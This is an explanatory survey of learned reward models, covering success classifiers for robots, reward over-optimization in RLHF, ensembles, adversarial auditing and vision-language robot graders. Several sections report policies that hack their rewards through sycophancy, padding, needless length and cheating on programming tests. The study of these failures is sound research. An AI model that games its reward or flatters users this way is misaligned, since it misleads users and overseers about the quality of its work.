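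Repeated updates pass these labels backward from the success examples. If the policy will reliably reach that next state in 50 steps, *F* is still about 0.15, whereas an ordinary success classifier might output nearly 0 for every state along the way.

The hammering task shows the advantage of learning from success examples. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) describes an earlier hand-written reward for the task, which included the distances from hand to hammer and from hammer to nail. The success examples show only the scene once the nail is in the board, yet the policy learned to pick up the hammer and use it. The method did better than all the alternatives on seven simulated manipulation tasks.

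Those experiments used 200 examples per task, but about 100 were enough for reaching, 20 for pushing an object and one for opening a drawer. A user can't easily tell in advance how many examples a task will need.

Replacing the success examples with states from whole expert demonstrations made the method fail, probably because the classifier then counted intermediate states as successes and the policy gained less reward from finishing the task.

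With camera images, the policy learned to reach for objects of sizes that the examples didn't include. Only recursive classification made progress on clearing an object off a table. But every method failed on image versions of the harder manipulation tasks.

### Errors that spread backward

Recursive classification can produce good policies even though its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers usually guard against overestimates by training two networks and using the lower prediction. For bin picking, the predictions were too low, and the team got much better results by using the higher prediction instead. Restricting the output to the valid range of 0 to 0.5 made no noticeable difference.

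The method calculates labels from its own predictions, so an overestimate in one state raises the labels of the states that lead to it. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in SQIL, a related method with no classifier that gives success examples a reward of 1 and all other states 0. With γ at 0.99, staying in a success state forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the most any state can be worth. In the experiments, however, the estimated values of other states rose above those of the success examples, and the policy pursued states that only seemed valuable. This is much like classifier exploitation, except that the error is in the predicted return.

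The remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × E[max(Q − Qmax, 0)² + max(Qmin − Q, 0)²].

*Q* is the estimated return, *Qmax* is the average estimate for the success examples, *Qmin* is the lowest possible return, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty removes impossible values, but it doesn't affect a failure that the network wrongly values at 90 out of 100.

Ablett and colleagues combined the penalty with practice on simpler tasks, such as reaching and grasping, each with its own success examples. On a simulated Panda arm, the policy solved all the tasks consistently with the penalty, whereas without it performance got worse as training continued. The penalty made no difference in two other groups of tasks, which may have been easier. On a real arm, with 50 examples per task, the combined method learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200.

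SQIL clearly beat recursive classification in Ablett and colleagues' experiments, but Eysenbach and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks only partly overlapped and each team used its own software, so it is unclear which basic method is better.

### Adapting larger reward models

More recent methods adapt a large pretrained model to the task. *Event2Reward* used five successful and five flawed attempts for each real-robot task, then froze the model. A person spent about a minute per task marking events in the flawed attempts, such as a dropped cup. From these marks, the model learns that progress is lower after the drop than before it, and nobody has to decide how much lower.

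A frozen model adapted from ten attempts will make mistakes, but *Event2Reward* limits what a policy can gain from them. If *p* is the model's estimate of progress, the reward is

r + γp(s′) − p(s),

where *r* is the true reward for completing the task. The added terms are the same kind that left AIRL's rewards ambiguous, and they cancel over an attempt. Suppose γ is 0.99 and *p* wrongly jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the gripper hides the object. The policy gains about 0.8, loses about 0.01 for every step it stays there, and loses the rest when it leaves or the attempt ends. In theory, mistakes in *p* therefore can't change which policy is best, though they can slow learning. The guarantee also requires *r* to be correct, so something must still detect success reliably.

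After 30 minutes of training on three real insertion tasks, policies succeeded 60.0% of the time with *Event2Reward*, 37.8% with *Robometer* adapted using the same ten attempts, and 23.3% with the true reward alone. But adding a learned reward can also lower success. On one set of simulated tasks, policies succeeded 66.4% of the time with the true reward alone, 56.4% when *Robometer*'s progress estimates were added, and 76.3% with *Event2Reward*. On another set, reducing *Event2Reward*'s adaptation data from an average of 20 attempts per task to 4 lowered success only from 72.2% to 67.0%.

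*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses five demonstrations to produce a short program that measures progress. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target. A language model writes the program that turns these points into a progress score, and an optimization routine sets the program's numerical constants. The program never receives the image, so it can't use background color as a clue. The same reward worked without retraining when the team moved the object, changed the camera angle or used a different object. It still depends on the tracker finding the right points.

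Xu and colleagues also point out a drawback of rewards that cancel when progress is undone. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns about as much as one that never picked it up, which makes it hard to learn from partial success. They add milestones that preserve credit for earlier progress.

*ProcVLM* (2026) reports adapting its model with one successful demonstration per task, with or without one example of each known type of failure. The adapted model became better at judging both successes and failures, whereas *Robometer* barely improved with the same data. This test used recorded attempts, so it doesn't show how accurate the adapted model would remain if a policy were trained to raise its scores.

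## Over-optimization measured against a known true reward

To measure how reliable a reward model remains as a policy trains against it, researchers must score the policy on the true objective throughout training. If the objective is for people to like a chatbot's answers, this means paying for many human judgments. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large model's judgments in place of people's.

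### Reward models that compare two answers

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A preference reward model is a classifier of pairs. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a success classifier, using the person's choice as the label. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

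The policy, however, trains on the score of a single answer. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and unlike a probability, a score can exceed 1. The policy can therefore keep gaining by raising the score, whereas under an accept-or-reject reward it would gain nothing more once an answer was accepted. The equivalent of a false positive is a worse answer that scores higher than a better one.

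### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against them. The gold model also scored the policies' answers, but the optimization never used those scores.

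They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws *n* answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, so the policy itself needs no training. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. In both cases they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-*n* this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

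or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. KL behaves like a squared distance, so they defined *d* = √KL. With the initial policy's gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). Roughly, α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

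If α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve, α − β − β log *d*, is zero when log *d* = 1, so the true score peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.72. It falls back to its starting value of zero when log *d* = 2, at *d* = 7.39, and reaches −1.5 at *d* = 10. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

The team chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000. The curve then predicted the results of an experiment up to *n* = 60,000 well, which was a fairly demanding test. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain, and can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in *d* fitted those results about as well, so the evidence is stronger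 for the rise and fall in true reward than for the logarithm in the formula.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the share of any increase in the score that is real, on average, is

variance of the true score/(variance of the true score + variance of the noise).

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the reward model's score is real. The true score rises more slowly than the reward model predicts, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

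### Larger models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning stayed nearly the same. The peak lies at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), so even a small decrease in β can move it considerably. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from *d* = 2.72 to 4.48 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Policy size made little difference to over-optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The comparison covered only two sizes, which is weak evidence for a trend.

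More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times didn't improve the result, whereas four times as much data did. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this effect, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set out to supply. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

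√min(log M, K).

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL. Beyond that budget, the formula gives a plateau rather than a decline because it describes the best possible use of the data, not the behavior of an imperfect reward model.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so these results hardly distinguish them. For larger reward models, √log *M* fitted significantly better. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test whether the rule holds when training changes a policy's parameters.

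In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy, but the true score at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. The effect was therefore like stopping early. At the same true score, the penalized policies had higher reward-model scores, which overstated their progress. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

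They also calculated what periodic retraining might achieve. If *k* successive reward models each guide an equal part of the distance *d*, and α and β stay the same, the true score rises by β*d* log *k*. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at *d* = 2.72 from 1.36 to about 3.2. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it must fail for large *k*, but it helps suggest why discriminators that keep training are so much harder to exploit.

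### A synthetic true reward and an exact one

With a gold model, researchers can label any number of answers and see exactly when the true score starts to fall. This setup isolates one source of failure, the mismatch between the reward model and whoever supplied the labels, but it can't reveal a mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model gives high scores to confident nonsense, a policy that learns to write it counts as a success. Gao and colleagues also note that their reward models may resemble the gold model more than they would resemble a person, because they all come from the same family of language models. None of their policies was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

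*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gold model with an exact calculation. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, so a program can compute which features determined each decision. The true score is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

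Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Later runs used flawed rewards. One of these rewards checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, a test that citing nearly every feature always passes. The policy learned to cite about eight features where three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so the two can diverge even when the true reward is known exactly.

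Before training, the team measured each reward's *selection error*, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher. Selection error and the share of training steps that gave any signal together predicted the damage fairly well. Rewards that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of error as rewards that scored them too low.

That ratio appears only after allowing for the many steps on which the overgenerous reward gave every explanation the same score and so provided no training signal. Without that adjustment, overrating and random noise look about equally harmful. A reward with no penalty for irrelevant features had a selection error of 0.132 and left the true score at 0.692, while random noise with an error of 0.143 left it at 0.678. In repeat experiments with other software and models, overrating again did more damage per unit of error, but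 the loss from the reward that ignored padding was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the gap.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimization. This summary of the theorem comes from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot reward models that look accurate but still mislead a policy. *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the trained policy's true reward.

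For example, suppose a policy gives good answers 50% of the time, useless ones 49.9% of the time, and harmful but flattering ones 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. A reward model trained on these answers scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the flattering ones a 2. Its average error is small, at 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. But the policy that maximizes this model's score gives only flattering answers, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

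Making the flattering answers rarer doesn't reduce the regret. If they were one in a million, the average error would be 0.000002 and the regret would still be 1. However small the average error, the error on a rare enough action can be large enough to ruin the policy.

The loss from over-optimization can be bounded if no action is rare in the data. If every action makes up at least a share δ of the data and the reward model's average error is ε, no single action's error can exceed ε/δ. The action that scores highest is then at most 2ε/δ worse than the best one, because the reward model can overrate the first by at most ε/δ and underrate the second by at most the same amount. This bound is of little use for a language model, which has so many possible answers that δ is practically zero.

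A KL penalty can help by limiting how far the policy moves, since it makes the optimal policy a reweighted version of the initial one. Let *w* be 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient, so a larger *w* means more optimization pressure.

| | Good | Useless | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| w = 3 | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| w = 5 | 77% | 1% | 23% |
| w = 10 | 2% | under 1% | 98% |

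At *w* = 3 the penalty works very well. Good answers start out 500 times as common as flattering ones, and the extra point of reward for flattery multiplies the relative odds of a flattering answer by only exp(3), or about 20. Flattering answers overtake good ones when exp(*w*) reaches 500, at *w* = 6.2. If flattering answers started out at one in a million, good answers would still make up 96% at *w* = 10.

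So when an error is rare in the data, the test set is less likely to reveal it, but the penalty is also more effective against it, provided that the data came from the initial policy. If the data came from somewhere else, this protection can disappear. Suppose flattering answers make up 0.1% of the data, but the initial policy's output is 10% flattering, 50% good and 40% useless. Then no setting of the penalty raises the share of good answers above 56%, because a penalty strong enough to hold back the flattering answers also prevents most of the useful learning.

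*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores rather than average reward, noting that averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most to the policy.

### Benchmarks that predict over-optimization

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy has only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies.

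Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for better benchmarks. They tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness can serve as the true reward. For each model, they ran best-of-*n* with up to 1,024 answers and fitted curves to the true and predicted rewards. Their measure of over-optimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. It is 0 when the reward model predicts the true reward perfectly, and any gap between the curves increases it, even while the true reward is still rising.

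They then built 16 benchmarks from different kinds of answers and checked how well scores on each predicted γ. One benchmark paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, much as the mathematics part of the popular RewardBench does. Scores on this benchmark explained 1% to 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could rank many pairs correctly from length.

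The best benchmark took three correct and three wrong solutions per problem from various models, and counted a problem as passed only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one. It explained 84% to 94% of the variation. This makes sense given the example above, because a single overrated wrong answer is enough to fail the problem and can also mislead a policy. Rewriting one model's answer in several styles worked much less well than collecting answers from different models.

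A benchmark can predict γ better than it predicts how good the trained policy will be. One benchmark explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in results after PPO training, while another explained over 83% of the variation in those results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, but with so few reward models the gap could also be chance. Outside mathematics, their design beat existing benchmarks on programming, but on safety the relationship was too unstable for a firm conclusion.

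### Ensembles

A well-known remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any answer they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

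Suppose one of the five reward models gives a bad answer a score of 5 and the others give it 0, while all five give a good answer 0.8. The bad answer scores higher on the mean, 1 to 0.8, but lower on the minimum, 0 to 0.8. Its variance is 4, so subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives it −1, while the good answer stays at 0.8. All three rules fail if all five models overrate the bad answer.

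The team also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-*n* up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The true score did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did when they were averaged and the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse.

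These are good results for a method that needs little compute, but they come from small models, with reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the label noise was random. Disagreement reveals random label errors because they affect each reward model a little differently, but a bias throughout the shared training data affects all five alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because its members all came from one language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution of possible rewards for each answer and using it to derive the cautious score. This gives the rules for combining scores a firmer basis, but a distribution learned from biased data can still assign high probability to wrong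 rewards.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for a reward model's errors before the real training begins. They train a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations, not just its score. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so the two improve together, much like the policy and discriminator in GAIL.

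Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the program picks as negatives mainly those that score higher than the human-preferred answer and, judging by the activations, differ unusually from the rejected answer. The good examples are preferred answers that also pass a task-specific check.

The Auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on

r × Aᵞ,

where *A* is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and γ is a setting, usually 2 (not Kim and colleagues' measure). In one test *A* averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring gives 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit keeps very little of its reward. The formula needs positive scores, since shrinking a negative score toward zero would reward the exploit.

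The team tested three known failures: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and cheating on programming tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models. The ensemble column shows results from averaging several reward models, and the next column shows results from a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers.

| | Before training | PPO | Ensemble | Retrained | Auditor |
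|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had introduced and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, which no other method managed. The comparison with the ensemble is a little unfair, because the ensemble used the mean, the weakest rule in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Cheating remained almost five times as common as before training, though that row depends on GPT-4's judgment of what counted as cheating.

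The Auditor's accuracy depends on the test. It misjudged between 4% and 9% of each kind of high-scoring answer. In another test its AUROC averaged 0.82, which is too low for both results to describe the same answers. The Auditor also transfers unevenly. When trained on sycophancy, it cut answer length by about half but lowered cheating only from 61.3% to 48.2%, so an Auditor could well miss a kind of exploit that the Hacker never found.

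The method requires access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that stem from the preference data itself. The Auditor is also a classifier, and it stays frozen while the final policy trains. They argue that training it against a Hacker that tried to evade it makes it robust enough for ordinary policy training. It was robust enough in their experiments, but a policy trained for longer or optimized more strongly would be more likely to exploit its remaining errors.

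## General-purpose vision-language reward models for robots

A vision-language model is trained on large collections of images and text. Unlike a classifier trained for one task, it can judge any task that a person can describe in a sentence. It takes the video of an attempt and the instruction as input, and it can misinterpret either one.

### From matching captions to answering questions

The early versions needed no robot data at all. In a survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several that scored how well an image matched a description. Rocamonde and colleagues did this in 2023. CLIP, a widely used model for this purpose, turns an image into a vector *u* and a sentence into a vector *v*, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between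 them:

r = u · v/(|u| |v|).

If *v* represents "an open drawer", the reward should rise as the drawer opens, and nobody has to collect examples. But the reward is a single similarity score for the whole image, and an image of a closed drawer also matches the phrase fairly well. Liang and colleagues point out that overall similarity can average away the changes that matter.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examines the errors in such scores and finds that false positives harm learning more than false negatives. Earlier methods kept rewarding the policy while the score stayed above a threshold, up to a cap. The paper proposes giving the reward only once and setting a high threshold based on the scores of pairs known to match. To accept 90% of true matches, for example, the threshold is the score that 90% of them exceed. A policy that finds a false positive can then collect the reward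 once, but gains nothing more by staying there.

The alternative is to ask the model a question. Du and colleagues, also in 2023, fine-tuned a vision-language model called Flamingo to answer whether a video showed the task accomplished. Such a model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. If *z*₁ is the logit for "yes" and *z*₀ the logit for "no", then

p = exp(z₁)/(exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

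can serve as the success probability, just like the output of a one-task classifier. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 1.4 for "yes" gives about 0.8.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is a recent detector of this kind with 27 billion parameters. It takes an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. On 268 attempts by a robot type well represented in its training data, its AUROC was 0.993, meaning a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 99.3% of the time. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 that the same model scored before robot training. With only the final frame, the AUROC fell to 0.776, so the earlier frames contain evidence that the final one lacks.

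The detector's probabilities were also less accurate in unfamiliar laboratories, where their average gap from the real frequency of success grew from about 3 percentage points to 15. A threshold chosen in one laboratory may therefore be wrong for another. Chen excluded 65 of the 200 community videos from the accuracy figures because their outcomes were ambiguous. He didn't train a policy with the detector.

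### Making failures out of successes

A reward model must recognize failure, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to turn these successes into examples of failure without filming anything new. Both assign a grade from 1 to 5 to the state at the end of an attempt. A 5 means every requirement is met, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed.

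The first way, *counterfactual relabeling*, keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove. The video gets a 5 if the instruction was to do that, partial credit if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if it was to clean the pot. One language model describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees, and another writes them out. The first model then checks the grades and rejects inconsistent sets.

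The other way, *clipping*, keeps the instruction but cuts the video short, for example before the pepper reaches the pot, so that it shows an unfinished attempt.

Lee and colleagues combined these examples with attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people grade how robot policies perform, so the attempts include natural failures. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, on about 45,000 graded examples to produce RoboReward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

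They retrained the smaller model without the manufactured failures to measure what those failures contributed. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and correct grades.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures nearly halved the model's error on the whole benchmark but did not reduce it on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, with its single type of robot, covers too few kinds of failure for a general model. That may be right, but the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were manufactured in the same way as the training failures. The result therefore shows that the model learned to recognize manufactured failures, but not how much training on them helps with natural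 failures on other robots.

Relabeled videos may help only partly, because they show a robot competently doing a different job, whereas a robot that fails may fumble the right object or put it in slightly the wrong place.

### The benchmark and its blind spots

The benchmark contains 2,831 attempts with 14 types of robot. A person checked every grade, and none of the task descriptions appeared in the training data. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

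| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Even the best model, RoboReward 8B, was off by two thirds of a grade on average, and its accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Its error was 0.10 on one dataset of picking and placing objects and 1.39 on one with a two-armed robot handling towels.

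GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the same model planned and checked the manufactured failures, and the people who verified the grades could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the grades originally came from human evaluators, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did before fine-tuning.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained specifically to reason about robots, but it made mistakes that a person would easily catch. In one video, the gripper missed the handle of a drawer and toppled to the side. The drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt a 5. In another video, the robot opened the drawer, and the model gave it a 2. In a third, the robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and the model also gave that attempt a 5.

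Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly, including a can labeled "Green Beans" in the background, but it described the gripper in the failed attempt as closing on the handle and pulling. They attribute this to the model filling in the usual course of such a task from partial evidence. If so, its false positives are systematic, because it may reward any attempt that begins like a success.

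### Training real robots

To find out how such errors affect training, Lee and colleagues compared three sources of reward for training a WidowX robot arm. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each of the two models graded the finished attempt from 1 to 5. Training lasted 6,000 steps, starting from a policy learned from demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
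|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B came within two trials out of 20 of the human-provided reward on the drawer task, but fell well short of it on the monkey task. Gemini's reward hardly improved the monkey policy. This is consistent with Gemini's tendency to accept a toy that is still hovering, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. With two tasks and so few trials, only the large differences are believable.

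### When accuracy on recorded attempts predicts performance

Lee and colleagues chose their five-grade scale after an experiment on simulated tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an older version of the same model, to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five grades. Policies trained with either kind of progress score did almost as well as those trained with the simulator's success signal, while policies trained with the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse.

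The difficulty lies in learning a binary reward accurately, not in using one, since the simulator's signal was itself binary. A likely reason is that a small error on a five-grade scale changes the reward by one grade, whereas a wrong binary label can score a failure as a complete success.

The team also compared each reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts with the success of the policy trained with it. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.83), which the team takes as evidence that a benchmark can predict how useful a reward model will be.

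However, the correlation was measured only across versions of one Qwen2.5-VL model, saved before fine-tuning and at different stages of it, and the policies were trained on three simulated tasks. The result shows that more training on the right data made this model a better reward, but leaves open whether accuracy can rank models with different designs and different systematic errors. In language models, benchmark accuracy has been a weak guide to the quality of the trained policy.

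*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares reward model designs. It uses each model to train the same policy on simulated tasks, with a new score every ten steps.

| Source of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked whether the task is complete | 57.6% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
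| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked about progress | 54.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

RoboReward 8B, the most accurate model on its own benchmark, left the policy slightly worse than before training. The comparison is rather unfair to it, because it was trained to grade finished attempts and here had to score unfinished ones. The differences are also small, with even the simulator's reward adding only five points, and each row depends on a single training run. Still, the models rank differently here than on the benchmark, and one model's usefulness changed with the question. Summing the scores of Wu and colleagues' three reward models gave 55.3%, less than any of the three alone.

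### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

In a successful demonstration of *T* frames, frame *t* can be labeled with progress *t*/*T*. This formula doesn't work for a failed attempt, because progress may rise, stall and fall, and labeling every frame by hand takes a lot of work. *Robometer* instead compares attempts, since it is often obvious which of two is better even when nobody can say how far either one got.

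The model builds on Qwen3-VL 4B and has three outputs. One estimates progress at each frame, another gives the probability of success at each frame, and the third predicts which of two videos better completes the instruction. Training minimizes the sum of their losses:

L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(preference).

The preference loss is the cross-entropy of a classifier of pairs, as in reward models for chatbots. The pairs come from three sources:

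- Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure. The failure needs no progress label.
- Attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The attempt at the other task is the worse one, and its progress label is zero throughout.
- A demonstration and a version that runs partly backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The progress labels fall during the reversed part.

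Every video is reduced to eight frames, because otherwise the model could use length as a clue to quality.

A policy in training produces one attempt at a time, so its reward comes from the progress and success outputs. Training on comparisons helps indirectly, because it trains the network that all three outputs share. It made the reward model better at distinguishing successful attempts from flawed ones, even when the training data contained only expert demonstrations.

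The training set has over a million attempts with 21 types of robot. On external benchmarks and new recordings from three institutions, *Robometer* ranked progress 14% better on average than earlier models and was 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from flawed ones. Policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative in each kind of application. The gain was much smaller in Wu and colleagues' simulation, at under two points over the starting policy, so the benefit evidently depends on the task and the training method.

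Liang and colleagues observe that a weakness of the backward videos is that they look nothing like a real failure such as dropping a cup, which the robot does in forward motion.

### Asking for more than a bare "yes"

A reward model can also filter attempts for a policy to imitate. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way to reduce practice on a real robot. The policy practices in a *world model*, which generates video of what would happen after each action. The reward model picks out the successes, and the policy trains on them together with real successes that people have labeled.

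Guo and colleagues checked the reward model's plain yes-or-no answers against human labels for 40 attempts.

| | Model answered "success" | Model answered "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

It accepted 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures, so *t* − *f* in the random-error formula is only 0.24. Eight of the 23 accepted attempts (35%) were failures, so a policy that imitated all 23 would learn partly from mistakes.

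The team then accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. The threshold may also have rejected real successes, but this mattered little because the world model can generate 500 attempts per task without moving the robot. The rates are rough estimates because they come from only 40 labeled attempts.

Even an accurate reward model can produce false positives when it judges imagined video, because the video can show success where the real robot would fail. After training only on expert demonstrations, the world model showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

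After two rounds, the average success rate on five types of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Training on the real successes alone reached 75.2%. The training put little pressure on the policy to exploit the reward model's errors, since it consisted of only two rounds of imitating accepted attempts, with no search for higher scores.

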